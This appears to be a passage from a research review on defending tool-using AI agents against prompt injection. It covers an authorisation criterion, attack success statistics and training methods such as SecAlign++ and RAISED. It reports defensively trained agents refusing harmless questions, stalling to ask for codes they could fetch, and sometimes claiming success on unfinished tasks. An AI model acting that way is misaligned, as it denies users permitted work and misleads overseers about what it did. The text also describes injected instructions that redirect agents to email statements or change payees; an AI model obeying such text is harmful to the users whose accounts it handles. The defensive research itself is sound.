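A reasonable criterion is that the user's task must need the action and the action must fall within what the user authorised. The table applies this criterion to the banking agent, assuming the agent can also read files and the user's inbox.

| User's request | Direction in a tool result | Does the task need it? | Did the user authorise it? | What the agent should do |
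| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March total | Enter the code sent to your inbox | Yes | Yes, if the user gave it the inbox for such purposes | Follow |
| March total | Card payments are in a separate list; open that too | Yes | Yes, it only involves reading | Follow |
| March total | Email the statement to an outside address | No | No | Ignore |
| March total | Update the gas company's details or the next payment will fail | No | No | Tell the user |
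| Adjust the rent as the landlord's notice requires | Pay a new amount | Yes | Yes | Follow |
| Adjust the rent as the landlord's notice requires | Pay a new amount to a new account | Only if the notice is genuine | Unclear | Check first |
| Do everything on my to-do list | Send money to a named person | Yes, read literally | Yes, read literally | Depends on who wrote the item |

The criterion works well in the first five rows. It can fail when the user has left part of the decision to a document, because an attacker who can edit the document can then write something that passes both tests. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves open. With no defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the request fixed both the action and its details, 63.9% when the agent had to read details such as the payee from a file, and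 87.5% when the file determined the action itself. The tasks differ in other ways too, but success rates against Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the same order.

Authorisation is also hard for models to judge when nothing else looks wrong. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, gave an email assistant ordinary business emails, some inviting it to confirm receipt and others claiming that it already had permission to. Sending a confirmation is correct if the user asked for replies, but it is a side action if the user asked only for a summary. In the summary-only cases, Llama 3.3 70B sent a confirmation 50% to 54% of the time, and a version trained to resist injections sent one 85% to 88% of the time. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that the training had taught the model to resist familiar attack patterns, which these emails didn't contain.

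In another of their tests, a colleague's email combined a request the user had authorised with one the user hadn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the unauthorised request 6% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for GPT-5.2. When the user added a sentence saying that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12% and the other two models' rates fell to zero. So some of the difficulty comes from users not stating the limits.

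### How defensive training goes too far

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) introduced the injection-resistant Llama in *Meta-SecAlign*. Their method, which Dhouib and colleagues call SecAlign++, takes ordinary instructions with accompanying data and inserts an unrelated instruction into the data. The original model writes one answer to the real instruction, with the inserted one absent, and another to the inserted instruction. Training then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make the first answer more likely relative to the second.

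An earlier version, SecAlign, always planted the instruction at the end of the data. The model learned to ignore whatever came last, which in an agent's first turn is the user's own request. SecAlign reduced Llama 3.3 70B's benign utility on AgentDojo from 59.8% to 6.2%, with an attack success rate of zero. Moving about half of the planted instructions to the beginning raised utility from 15.5% to 84.5% in otherwise identical training. The original model scored lower than this because it often failed to produce a working tool call. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shortcut in a Llama 3 model trained with StruQ, a related defence. Given two harmless exam questions in one prompt, the model refused the first 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time.

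Dhouib and colleagues found a subtler failure that remains after the change of position. They told a Gemma agent to change an account password without further help. A tool sent a verification code to an inbox that the agent could read. The original model fetched the code and changed the password, but the defensively trained model stopped and asked the user for the code.

Dhouib and colleagues give seven such tasks for Gemma, none of which contained an injection. The original model completed all seven. The model trained with SecAlign++ left four unfinished, and the one trained simply to imitate safe responses left all seven unfinished, sometimes while claiming success. On four tasks for Nemotron, an Nvidia model, the SecAlign++ version failed two and the imitation version failed all four. They picked these tasks to illustrate the problem, so the counts don't show how common it is. Li, Wen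 and colleagues also found that agents frequently stopped to ask for confirmation at steps such as requesting a one-time code. This lowered utility, so they added an instruction to complete every task without asking.

Dhouib and colleagues attribute this to a lopsided training signal, which consistently pushes the model away from following directions in tool results and gives it little reason to follow them when it should. SecAlign++ fits this description closely, since every training example contains a planted instruction and none contains a tool call.

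### Learning from a copy that never saw the injection

In RAISED (Dhouib et al., October 2026), a frozen copy of the model solves a task with no injection present, and a second copy learns to behave the same way when the injection is there. This training uses no rewards or penalties.

1. The frozen copy invents a small simulated environment with three to six working tools, a user request and a success check. The developers steer it towards tasks that can't succeed unless the agent acts on something a tool returns, such as an error message naming the correct record. In some, the useful direction is worded much like an injected instruction.
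2. The frozen copy attempts the task, and the system keeps only runs that pass the check.
3. In a separate call, the frozen copy writes an injected instruction and chooses where to put it in one of the tool results. It doesn't see the user's request.
4. The trained copy reads the successful run, with the injection inserted in half of the cases. At each word (strictly, each token) that the agent wrote, it learns to give every possible next word the probability that the frozen copy gave it without the injection.

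The loss to minimise, summed over the positions i that the agent wrote, is

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\sum_i\sum_v q_i(v)\,\ln\frac{q_i(v)}{p_\theta(v\mid h'_i)}$$

where q_i(v) is the frozen copy's probability for next word v and p_θ(v | h′_i) is the trained copy's, given a history h′_i that may include the injection. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match.

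In the banking example, the frozen copy's input shows ordinary March payments, which give it almost no reason to email anyone. Suppose it has a 0.1% probability of starting an email call, and everything else it might do is grouped into a single alternative. The loss at that point then depends on how likely the trained copy is to start the email call after reading the injected instruction.

| Trained copy's probability of starting the email | Loss |
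| --- | --- |
| 95% | 2.98 |
| 40% | 0.50 |
| 4% | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 0 |

The calculation doesn't include whether the agent would go on to report the right total, so an agent that obeys the injected instruction gets no credit for also getting the total right. The signal is also strongest for an agent that nearly always obeys injected instructions, whereas a penalty under GRPO has almost no effect on such an agent.

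RAISED needs no list of forbidden actions, because changing the payee departs from the frozen copy's behaviour just as emailing the statement does, and so would an unforeseen side action. Useful directions stay in the tool result in both versions, and the frozen copy followed them, so the trained copy learns to follow them too. RAISED never states the two-part criterion and relies instead on whatever judgement the original model already has.

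### Results against fixed attacks

Dhouib and colleagues tested three models on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Each cell gives the original model, then SecAlign++, then RAISED, in per cent.

| Model and test | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, AgentDojo | 84.5 / 77.3 / 83.5 | 64.0 / 74.8 / 80.5 | 39.5 / 1.1 / 1.0 |
| Gemma, AgentDyn | 61.7 / 45.6 / 60.0 | 55.5 / 46.2 / 55.5 | 53.4 / 1.0 / 1.6 |
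| Nemotron, AgentDojo | 48.5 / 50.2 / 50.2 | 39.9 / 47.7 / 46.4 | 11.7 / 4.0 / 0.5 |
| Nemotron, AgentDyn | 25.0 / 22.2 / 25.0 | 19.6 / 20.7 / 25.4 | 17.6 / 7.8 / 1.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, AgentDojo | 88.7 / 88.7 / 87.3 | 80.0 / 84.2 / 84.1 | 5.8 / 1.9 / 0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, AgentDyn | 66.7 / 70.0 / 68.3 | 64.8 / 67.0 / 65.1 | 4.2 / 1.5 / 0.1 |

For Gemma on AgentDojo, RAISED matched SecAlign++ on security and lost one point of benign utility, compared with seven for SecAlign++. The share of attacked runs that were "task only" also rose, from at most 60.5% before training to at least 79.5% afterwards.

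Gemma's results on AgentDyn illustrate what a task-completion reward misses. The agent completed the user's task in 55.5% of attacked runs both before and after training, while attack success fell from 53.4% to 1.6%. A reward for completion alone would have given the two versions the same average score.

RAISED's advantage over SecAlign++ on Gemma does not generalise well to the other models. On Qwen, SecAlign++ had slightly higher utility than RAISED on every measure, and on Nemotron RAISED's clearest gain was in security. Even on Gemma, much of the difference came from the training examples. When the researchers applied DPO to RAISED's tasks, benign utility on AgentDyn was 55.6%, which accounts for 10.0 of the 14.4 points between SecAlign++ and RAISED. The remaining 4.4 points are hard to distinguish from variation between training runs. Without the steering towards tasks with useful directions,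 RAISED's score fell from 60.0% to 56.7%.

This is encouraging for the methods in earlier sections, because a developer who trains with penalties could add the same kind of task. An agent that ignored every direction would then fail some of those tasks and lose reward. Nobody appears to have tested this.

One clear benefit of matching the frozen copy is that the model changes less elsewhere. On 500 ordinary questions, with identical training data, the KL divergence from the original Gemma was about 0.001 for RAISED's method, 0.03 for DPO and around 0.05 for imitation. Such drift can damage a model's other abilities, as happened with longer SecAlign++ training. On Nemotron, doubling the number of steps cut attack success on AgentDojo from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the model's score on a set of short programming problems fell from 64.6% to 13.4%.

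### Attacks that adapt to the defence

All of these attacks were fixed in advance. Dhouib and colleagues also tried an automated attacker that learns from its successes, but it had no successes to learn from against most of the models. They rightly do not count its failure as evidence of robustness.

Other defences have looked just as good at this stage. In tests by Ma and colleagues on GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but adaptive attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model kept attack success on AgentDojo to 1.9%. When Chen and colleagues let an attacker use the model's internal parameters, attacks succeeded 47.1% of the time, though on a simpler test with a single exchange and no tools.

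The closest evidence for RAISED's approach comes from other work on consistency training, which teaches a model to behave similarly across related inputs. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) lists earlier uses against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), jailbreaks and drifting personas. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) applied it to injections, again in single exchanges without tools. They compared matching the model's output across related inputs, as RAISED does, with matching its internal activity just before it responds.

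On GPT-OSS-20B, one set of fixed attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against output matching and 29.6% against internal matching. Against an attacker trained on each defended model, output matching did worse, with a 57.4% attack success rate compared with 37.0% for internal matching. Neither method held up on a small Gemma model. RAISED might do better than the output matching in this study because it trains on whole agent runs and copies the probabilities of many possible words instead of one written answer. However, its 1% on AgentDojo is not much evidence that it would.

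RAISED also trains the copy only on runs in which the agent behaved correctly, so the copy isn't trained to recover after a first wrong step. Chen and colleagues mention a newer method, SecOPD, that uses on-policy distillation against adaptive injections. On-policy distillation corrects the model on text it generated itself, including its mistakes.

### What the copy inherits

RAISED can't correct anything the original model does without an injection. Suppose a banking agent, asked to update one standing payment, also cancels another that looks like a duplicate. The success check in step 2 must fail at the start of the run and pass at the end, but a run can meet that condition and still include a change nobody requested. The cancellation would then become part of the target. Like a task-completion reward, the check misses the extra action, but here the omission affects which examples are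 chosen rather than the score.

Copying may also make a fault worse. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven consistency methods to open models deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods usually reduced reward hacking, but they increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it. None of these models was a tool-using agent, so it is unclear whether the methods would make unrequested side actions more or less common.

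### When nothing in the text separates the two

The landlord's notice with a new account number is a harder case than any of these. Suppose 90% of such notices in training are genuine and the rest are planted, and the agent can't tell them apart from the text or from anything else it knows. The frozen copy's examples change the payee when the notice is genuine and leave it alone when the notice is planted. The trained copy minimises its loss by changing the payee 90% of the time in both cases.

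No other training method can avoid this. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that an agent must act with the same probability in two situations it can't distinguish, so making it less likely to obey the false notice makes it equally less likely to obey the true one. The proof doesn't establish how often agents face situations they can't distinguish, which depends on what they can verify. For example, the agent could check the sender's identity cryptographically, look up the landlord's details in an earlier contract, or ask the user.

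The defensively trained agents asked the user about the verification code. This was a failure because the agent could fetch the code itself and the user had asked not to be involved. Asking would be right for a new payee. Some of RAISED's training tasks require the agent to ask the user for a missing value, but the published description includes none where the agent must ask because it has reason to doubt a value it already has.
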